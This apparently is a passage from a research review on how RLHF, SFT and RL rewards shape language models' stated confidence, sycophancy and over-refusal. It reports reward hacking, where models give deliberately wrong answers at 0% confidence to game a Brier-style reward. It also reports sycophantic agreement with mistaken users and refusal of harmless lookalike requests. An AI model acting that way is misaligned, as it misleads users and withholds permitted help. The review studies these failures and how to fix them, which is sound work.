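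*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone experimentally, using hidden instructions that told models to respond authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses. They reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers' checks found fewer. This was apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers also gave the cautious responses the lowest quality ratings.

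This is the best evidence that raters reward a confident tone, and it suggests a reason other than taste, which is that people mistake confidence for accuracy. However, the instructions changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the error comparison, but the remaining responses differed in length and content.

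### Confidence scores on identical responses

A reward model can be tested more cleanly than a person because it will score two copies of the same text independently. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used RewardBench, a standard set of paired better and worse responses. They added a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random low score (0 to 3) or high score (7 to 10) to each response. The reward models favoured the copy with the higher confidence score when two copies were otherwise identical, whether the response was the better or worse of its original pair. When the better response carried the low score and the worse one the high score, they chose the worse response much more often than before the scores were added.

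When copies of a response are identical except for the stated confidence score, only the score can explain a difference in their rewards. It's less clear that raters taught the reward models this bias, because preference datasets seldom contain such scores. The reward models may have generalised from confident wording.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, both with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. In PPO-M they gave the reward model further training on the doctored copies. It learned to score a preferred response higher when it carried high confidence, and a rejected response higher when it carried low confidence. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation instead:

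adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above the running average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 and stating 10% adds 0.8. Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct.

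A flaw in PPO-C is that an honest stated confidence of 60% never earns the highest expected reward. The reward adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, so the expected reward is highest at 0 if the response's expected score is below average and at 1 if it is above.

The results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over six question sets on which the model answered directly, were as follows:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
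|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO with confidence requests, unmodified reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six question sets in these runs, although the paper describes it as degrading calibration. The training prompts never asked for a confidence score. When some did, and the unmodified reward model scored the replies, ECE rose above the SFT level on five of the six sets. The bias seems to matter most when the rewarded text includes stated confidence scores.

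PPO-M used the same prompts as that run and changed only the reward model, so the drop from 0.46 to 0.37 is direct evidence that the reward affects stated confidence. PPO-M scored about the same as ordinary PPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (8.05 against 8.00). The corrections brought the general level of confidence nearer to accuracy, but they didn't make confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

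### Right and wrong answers with a hedge

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, supplied the complete answers that the early test lacked. They start from the order in which a reward model that can do the task ought to score four kinds of answer, from highest to lowest:

1. a correct answer, stated plainly
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
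4. a wrong answer, stated plainly

A reward model should score a correct answer lower when it is hedged and a wrong answer higher, but it should never score a hedged correct answer below a wrong one. The researchers tested this by comparing a single hedged template, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", with "The answer is" on four sets of questions covering arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. They used five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, which is built on the DeBERTa network.

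Overall, every model preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer won 62.6% of the time. Hedging the correct answer also made the models less likely to score it above a plain wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Plain correct answer beats hedged one, on questions the model ranks correctly | The same, on questions it ranks wrongly |
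|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 99% | 91% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 98% | 94% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 97% | 92% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 22.6 | 95% | 74% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 70% | 54% |

The last two columns are unweighted averages over the four question sets. The oldest model has the smallest penalty, so the problem has not gone away in newer reward models. Skywork Llama 8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper appeared, but on arithmetic it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

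Reward models did somewhat better with explicit confidence labels than with hedged sentences. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether each reward model gave higher labels better scores on questions it could answer. The correlation was practically zero for DeBERTa but 0.35 for Skywork Llama 8B. In at least one strong reward model, then, the score for a confidence label depends partly on correctness, even though the model penalises hedged sentences almost indiscriminately.

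### Whether hedges deserve the penalty

One can object that many hedges are useless. If a model adds "I'm not entirely sure" to everything, users can't tell from the phrase which answers to check, and a rater is right to prefer the shorter version. This objection applies to the template test, because the researchers attached the same hedge to right and wrong answers. It also applies to some of the rater evidence, because Movva and colleagues' HH-RLHF category combines expressing uncertainty with dodging the question, and dodging deserves a lower rating.

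The objection justifies a small deduction for hedging, enough to rank a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, but not enough to rank a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one, which would favour tidier wording over the right answer. When an answer is wrong, even a stock hedge can help, since people seldom relied on hedged openings in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork collection favoured vague statements and jargon more than people did, which is evidence against the idea that reward models penalise hedges for being empty wording. Fein and colleagues also found that they could largely remove the hedging penalty by subtracting one direction from a reward model's internal activity. This reduced the fall in accuracy to less than 2 points for every model, while average accuracy on RewardBench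 2 stayed at 70.1%. The result suggests that the penalty contributes little to judging quality, although the benchmark may contain few hedges.

A reward can encourage useful hedges only if it scores them differently on right and wrong answers, which these reward models mostly don't do. Fein and colleagues didn't train language models on the scores, so their results don't show how much the penalty would affect an assistant's behaviour.

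### Raters and agreeable answers

Training on raters' preferences could also make models sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

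The researchers also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic reply, because the researchers had picked it from 4,096 samples for its high score from another reward model and the correction offered no explanation. The sycophantic reply usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, so some of their errors may reflect ignorance of the facts rather than a preference for agreement.

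Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the cases in which the user was correct. Overall, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These results suggest that raters don't reward flattery in general, but some groups do on some subjects. Even preferences for warranted agreement could mislead a reward model if it learns to favour agreement without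 learning when it is warranted.

Fein and colleagues found that five current reward models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time, on questions the models could otherwise answer correctly.

Training against such a reward model doesn't necessarily make an assistant more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell, though they fell further when the researchers prompted the reward model to value truth. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, as were the supervised fine-tuning checkpoints of other models.

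Many developers now use a language model as the rater, and its written instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using a judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasised the value than when they suppressed it. For values picked at random, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

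## Training experiments on confidence

Researchers who train a model themselves can start several runs from the same weights, change one part of the training, as Leng and colleagues did with the reward model, and attribute any difference in confidence to that change. Most of these experiments are limited to models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and fairly short runs. The results also depend on whether the starting model was a base model or a finished assistant, because each run builds on what that model had already learned.

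### Rewarding correctness alone

Ma and colleagues, who theorize that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLVR, also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO for about 120 steps, rewarding only correct answers. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as ECE restricted to groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

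Ordinary ECE fell over the same run, from 0.311 to 0.248, as accuracy on five sets of problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. By the paper's printed formula, the restricted measure is part of ECE and can't exceed it, so the researchers presumably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. In that case, the measure can rise just because mildly overconfident groups drop out of the average. When the researchers used stated confidence instead of token probabilities, both measures fell.

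So the model's confidence rose, but whether it became more overconfident depends on the measure. AUROC, however, fell for both token probabilities (from 0.80 to 0.75) and stated confidence (from 0.61 to 0.53), so confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

The starting model that Ma and colleagues call "Base" was the finished assistant with its long reasoning mode turned off, so their run shows what extra RLVR does to a model that was already very confident.

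Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used GRPO to train a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make many questions hard to answer. When the reward depended only on correctness, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%) and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

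A model that always stated 100% confidence would produce almost exactly these figures. Its ECE would equal its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, and its AUROC would be 0.50, matching the result in both cases. The same arithmetic puts the base model's average stated confidence at roughly 93%, so RLVR turned very high stated confidence into practically constant certainty. This rise was a side effect, because stating a confidence level was not part of the training.

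### Supervised fine-tuning with and without marked mistakes

Neither experiment included a run of SFT on the same problems, so neither can show whether reinforcement learning is worse for confidence than other training. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made that comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and trained it for 1,600 more steps with SFT, GRPO or DPO. All three methods used the same examples from seven benchmarks, and the researchers tested the resulting models on those seven. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

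| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper concludes that both methods degrade confidence. The gain in accuracy is large enough to account for most of GRPO's drop in ECE. In the paper's table, SFT did far better than either method.

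The training data help to explain why. Xie and colleagues included the model's own right and wrong answers, each paired with the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No". Suppose that 60% of the answers of some kind are right and the model can't tell which. SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%. GRPO awarded one point for a correct verdict, so always saying "Yes" scores 0.60 points on average, while saying it 60% of the time scores only 0.52. DPO also pushes the model towards always saying "Yes", and the push is strong because the study's β was only 0.05.

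The trivia results follow this pattern closely. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. In one group, the GRPO-trained model was right 44% of the time, but its average confidence was 1%. In the next group, it was right 67% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%. In the corresponding groups, the SFT-trained model was right 44% of the time with an average confidence of 46%, and right 64% of the time with an average confidence of 64%. GRPO made the model too sure that some answers were wrong and too sure that others were right, with a jump in confidence near the point where "Yes" becomes more likely to be correct than "No".

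SFT doesn't always improve calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on general collections of instructions and responses, then gave them two multiple-choice tests in up to 42 languages. Calibration generally worsened, most of all in Gemma 2 2B. On one of the tests, its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317 after training on the OpenHermes dataset, while its accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. In Yoruba, a language absent from the training data, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. Mistral 7B was the one exception to the general pattern, becoming slightly better calibrated on the harder test.

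The researchers reduced the damage with label smoothing. Ordinary SFT trains the model towards a probability of 100% for each token in the sample response. Label smoothing spreads part of that probability, here 10%, evenly over all possible tokens, so near-certainty raises the loss. This lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model, training data and test. For Gemma 2 2B, ECE fell from 0.317 to 0.044, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Label smoothing discourages high probabilities whether or not they are justified, so it doesn't teach the model which answers are more likely to be wrong.

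SFT most likely helped in one study and hurt in the other because the training data differed. Xie and colleagues trained on questions from the same benchmarks they tested on and marked the model's mistakes as mistakes, whereas general instruction data mostly provide good responses to imitate. This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, according to which SFT produces calibration only on questions like those in the training data. The choice of data also mattered within the multilingual study, where Gemma 2 2B's ECE reached 0.317 with OpenHermes but only 0.185 with Tülu 3's SFT data.

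However, the two studies also started with models that differed widely in calibration. The base models had ECEs as low as 0.023, which left little room for improvement, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 0.163. To settle the question, someone would have to train each study's starting models on the other study's kind of data.

### Making honest confidence pay

Reinforcement learning can also train stated confidence directly. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is one point for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty:

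reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²

As in the Brier score, the outcome is 1 or 0, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c². If the answer's chance of being right is *p*, averaging the two cases gives

expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance and grows in both directions from there. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are as follows:

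| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The linear adjustment in PPO-C never made 60% the best figure to report. Here the square does.

The model also has to choose which answer to give. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the A, B and C example, the expected rewards are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so A remains the best choice.

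This depends on the point for correctness. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues tried this with the 3-billion-parameter post-trained Qwen2.5, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every question set. Doubling the penalty while keeping the point for correctness also rewards wrong answers, but only on hard questions. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its best expected reward becomes 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest.

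With the standard penalty, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, against 0.37 for the correctness-only reward, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other question sets, which the model hadn't trained on, its ECE was 0.21. That is about half the base model's ECE, but still too high for users to rely on.

RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure, and this prompt alone could have produced the improvement. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on correctness alone, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its ECE was still only 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward.

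### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR applies one combined reward to the whole response, so the confidence penalty also affects the reasoning. Ma and colleagues argue that this interferes with learning to answer correctly, and their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), keeps the two apart. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. The reward for a correct answer changes only the probabilities of the tokens before the marker. A different reward changes only those of the confidence tokens:

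confidence reward = −|stated confidence − target|

The target combines the correctness of this answer with the fraction of the model's eight sampled answers to the same question that were correct. With equal weights and six of the eight correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for an incorrect one.

Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model's stated confidence. Plain GRPO reached 0.372 and RLCR, in the same setup, reached 0.139, so most of DCPO's drop comes from rewarding confidence rather than from separating the rewards.

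DCPO's main claimed advantage over RLCR is accuracy, at 60.8% against 56.5%. RLCR scored 3.9 points below plain GRPO (60.4%), but less than one point below GRPO when that model also had to state its confidence (57.4%), as RLCR models always do. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from stating confidence rather than from training for calibration. An ablation is stronger evidence for DCPO, because without the separation its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

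Tan and colleagues point out a theoretical flaw in the confidence reward. It isn't a proper scoring rule, under which a model would earn the most on average by stating its true confidence. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, then with equal weights the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Average absolute error is lowest at the more common target, so the model does best by stating 80% confidence instead of 60%.

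Using only the share of correct answers as the target would remove this incentive, but when Ma and colleagues did so, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.128 to 0.209. The behaviour that would maximise the reward is evidently a poor predictor of how a model behaves after 120 steps of training on one set of problems and testing on others.

### Better calibration, same ranking

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a limit to rewards of this kind in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. While they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model was mostly switching between a few high confidence values that it used often. This brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

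Wang and colleagues trace this to the starting model. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other post-trained models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the responses it samples, so a confidence figure that the model rarely states has few chances to earn a reward. If a model says "20%" once in a hundred responses and the algorithm samples eight responses to each question, that figure will appear for about one question in 13. They prove that the expected push towards or away from a figure shrinks in proportion to the probability that the model states it.

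As a result, the trained model was only a little less confident on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper's test results are more encouraging than its training curves. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 for the starting model to 0.82 on eight mathematics sets, and from 0.66 to 0.69 on eight sets covering other subjects. Four of the five confidence-training methods improved AUROC on both groups. The exception was C3RL. On the mathematics sets, it lowered ECE from 0.34 to 0.28 but also lowered AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68, so training can improve calibration without improving the ranking of answers.

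These tests also compared RLCR and DCPO a second time, and separating the rewards made little difference. DCPO had the lower ECE on mathematics (0.12 against 0.14), while RLCR had the lower ECE on the other subjects (0.31 against 0.32). RLCR was slightly more accurate on mathematics, and the two were equally accurate on the other subjects.

To address this, Wang and colleagues add a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness. They then select equal numbers of responses for every target, so that the model trains on low confidence levels as often as high ones. It learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. Starting RLCR from this checkpoint cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics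 and from 0.31 to 0.18 outside mathematics, and raised AUROC on both.

The SFT round alone is another case in which SFT improved calibration because mistakes were marked. It lowered ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics and from 0.47 to 0.25 on the other subjects. But AUROC on the other subjects fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model had become worse at picking out wrong answers even though its general level of confidence had improved.

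### Before, during and after reasoning

All these studies measure confidence at a single point, usually after the answer. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), Li, Du and colleagues measured it before, during and after reasoning on mathematics problems. They started with the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B and trained it further in three ways: SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model, GRPO with a correctness-only reward, and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and the stronger model supplies target probabilities for every token.

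Their confidence score reflects how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. It isn't a percentage, so we can't calculate its ECE, but we can check whether higher scores go with better results. The researchers tested whether the score before the model started reasoning distinguished problems it would solve from those it wouldn't. For scores after it finished, they compared an ordinary majority vote among complete solutions with a vote among only the most confident 10%.

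| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

On-policy distillation gave the most useful confidence before reasoning. The GRPO-trained model's early confidence tended to be higher on problems it went on to fail. By the end of the reasoning, however, its confidence was clearly higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones, and it was the only one of the three trained models to benefit from the filtered vote. In the distilled model, confidence became higher for wrong solutions than for correct ones later in the reasoning.

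Li and colleagues stopped solutions during reasoning when confidence dropped too low, cutting token use to 30% of the original. This generally improved the accuracy of the remaining solutions most after SFT. On AIME 2024, a competition exam, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% after SFT, from 20.8% to 26.5% after distillation, and from 21.6% to 22.9% after GRPO. On one easier set, accuracy rose more after distillation than after SFT.

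Some of these averages depend on small numbers of problems. Over half of GRPO's gain from the filtered vote comes from AIME 2025, where the gain is three or four of the exam's 30 problems. The researchers also trained all the models from one starting model and tested them only on mathematics. Still, the result complicates the finding by Ma and colleagues that GRPO lowers AUROC. A model trained with a correctness-only reward may have confidence that is uninformative at one point and informative at another, so a study that measures it only once could find either.

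### The reward or reinforcement learning itself

Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that how overconfident a model becomes after reinforcement learning depends on the reward. They compared eight rewards, ranging from correctness alone to rewards that penalise overstated confidence more heavily than understated confidence. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was most overconfident after training on correctness alone and well calibrated with the RLCR reward. Across the range, the models' bias tended to move from overconfidence towards underconfidence, and two newer models showed a similar trend. One run, in which the model often broke the required answer format, did not fit the trend.

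Models trained on correctness alone end up overconfident partly because the reward doesn't correct the overconfidence they started with. Training can also raise their stated confidence as a side effect, as it did in the experiment by Damani and colleagues.

The algorithm can still cause overconfidence when the reward is sound. When Bereket and Leskovec used GRPO on their biological prediction task, the reward was highest for honest probabilities, yet the ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.04 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They attribute the overconfidence to this division, which shrinks scores more when they are more spread out. GRPO scores a group of predictions against the same outcome. Suppose the outcome occurs 80% of the time and the model's predictions range from 70% to 95%. Their logarithmic reward is between −0.36 and −0.05 when the outcome occurs, and between −1.2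 and −3.0 when it doesn't. The scores that penalise bold predictions are the more spread out, so the division weakens that penalty, and weakens it further as the predictions become bolder.

A confidence reward can still work in question answering despite this flaw. DCPO, which keeps the division by the standard deviation, cut ECE by more than two thirds. The flaw also cannot explain why the correctness-only models in Tan and colleagues' comparison were so overconfident, because the researchers had switched the division off.

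The reward affects a model's stated confidence more than the use of reinforcement learning as such. Reinforcement learning can leave a model saying "100%" to everything, but with a different reward it can bring the model's stated confidence close to its accuracy, at least on questions like those it trained on.

RLCR still rewards a model most for giving the most likely answer every time, so it doesn't calibrate confidence measured by repeated sampling. In the A, B and C example, an ideally trained model would accurately state 60% confidence in A but always answer A, so repeated sampling would measure its confidence as 100%.

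## Training experiments on refusal

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful responses. The resulting models often refuse harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones, even though the training data contains no such refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces the problem with the example of a model that learns to refuse "How do I shoot someone?" and might then also refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

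A toy model shows how correct examples can have this effect. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are the sum of the weights of the prompt's features, and every weight starts at zero. "How do I shoot someone?" has three features: it is a request, it contains "shoot", and it names a human target. A training step towards refusal raises all three weights by 1, because the example doesn't indicate which feature made the request harmful. The log-odds of refusing rise by 3 for this question, by 2 for the photo question, which shares two of the features, and by 1 for a question about hurricanes, which shares only one.

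Adding a step towards helping with the photo question returns the weights for "request" and "shoot" to 0 and lowers a new weight, for "photo", to −1. The log-odds of refusal are then 1 for shooting someone and −1 for shooting a photo, so the toy model treats the two questions differently. Learning this difference required a helpful response to a harmless request that looks like a harmful one (a lookalike).

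### Harmless words in harmful requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose much the same explanation for real models. They call the harmless part of a harmful training request a refusal trigger. To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o change each harmful request just enough to make it harmless. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it "legally and securely". They then had GPT-4o reword each trigger in three ways, from a close paraphrase to a loose one that could drop most of the details.

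A version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals largely removed refused 4% of the triggers and 2% of the loosest rewordings. After SFT with 20% of the weight on refusals and 80% on helpful responses, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the loosest rewordings. Refusal had spread from the harmful requests to their harmless wording, and it spread less as the wording changed. But the loosest rewordings are also shorter and more general, so similarity may not explain the whole difference.

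The better evidence comes from changing the training data. Xue and colleagues first took their helpful examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, using about 22,000 of them. They then replaced these with only 248 examples built from the triggers. For the shooting question, this is like adding harmless questions about shooting, with helpful responses. They did this with both SFT and RLVR, starting from the same Llama 3 model:

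| Share of requests | Before training | SFT, Alpaca | SFT, triggers | RLVR, Alpaca | RLVR, triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Lookalikes refused (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
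| Harmful requests not refused (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The trigger examples greatly reduced over-refusal but also made the model less safe. With RLVR, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model failed to refuse tripled. All these figures come from phrase matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, even if the reply contains nothing harmful.

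Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals of harmless requests below the starting level. But across their four combinations of model and training method, 16 of the 20 refusal rates stayed above that level. The method limits the increase in these refusals caused by refusal training but does not eliminate it.

Building the helpful examples from looser rewordings of the triggers raised refusals of general requests from 21% to between 55% and 60%, and lowered failures to refuse on SORRY-Bench from 8% to about 4%. This supports the trigger account, because helpful examples reduced refusals of harmless requests most when they used the same wording as the harmful requests.

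The training method also affected how far refusal spread. With the Alpaca data, the SFT model refused nearly all school arithmetic, while the RLVR model refused none. Both refused almost every lookalike request. The RLVR objective penalised moving away from the starting model, which may have kept the model from refusing requests that looked nothing like the harmful ones.

### How one update changes other responses

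Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, replace the toy model's shared features with a quantity that researchers can measure in a real network. When a training step makes a refusal of prompt *x* more likely, it also changes the chance of refusing another prompt *x′*:

change in probability of refusing *x′* ∝ similarity(*x′*, *x*)

The similarity between two prompts is large if the same change to the weights has a similar effect on the model's output for both. In the toy model, it is the number of features the prompts share. The shooting question shares 3 features with itself, 2 with the photo question and 1 with the hurricane question.

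Lu and colleagues estimated the similarity for small sets of prompts, using only the first token of the reply. Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes were highly similar, and their similarity barely changed during refusal training. By this measure, ordinary SFT teaches the model to refuse without first teaching it to tell the two kinds of request apart.

Refusal spread even to requests that don't look dangerous. Lu and colleagues added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases while they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. For "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", the total reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. That figure comes from one prompt, but the refusal probability also rose sharply across 300 ordinary prompts. Many tests would miss the rise because they have the model always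 pick the most likely token. With random sampling, a refusal probability of 10% would produce about one refusal in ten replies.

Their remedy, called DCR, adds a stage before ordinary refusal training. The researchers show the model 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes, without any responses. A contrastive loss pushes the internal representations of harmful requests away from those of lookalikes, and pulls representations of the same kind together. "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" should depend less on the same weights, so that learning to refuse the first has less effect on the second.

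As a control, Lu and colleagues put lookalikes into the SFT data in the usual way. The lookalikes came from XSTest, so the other benchmarks are a fairer test:

| Model | Training | Lookalikes answered, OR-Bench | Lookalikes answered, OKTest | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Refusal training | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | With lookalikes in SFT | 69% | 76% | 77% |
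| | DCR first | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal training | 34% | 87% | 95% |
| | With lookalikes in SFT | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| | DCR first | 71% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 59% | 89% | 93% |
| | With lookalikes in SFT | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| | DCR first | 85% | 92% | 91% |

DCR did better than the control. Safety changed little, except in the smallest model, where it clearly improved. But DCR lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%.

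These models also over-refused much less than the one that Xue and colleagues trained with Alpaca data, so the Alpaca data alone can't explain why a model would refuse school arithmetic. The weight given to refusals or the length of training probably matters a great deal.

### What a refusal says

Kim and Kim kept the requests the same and changed the responses, whereas the experiments described above changed the requests or the model's representations of them. Most refusals in safety datasets consist of a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a reason. A response to "How do I shoot someone?" could omit the stock statement and explain that shooting people is illegal and can kill them.

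They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, using a language model to rewrite the responses to the harmful requests in several forms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares of requests that the model complied with were as follows:

| Training response to harmful requests | Lookalikes, XSTest | Lookalikes, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
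| Statement and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
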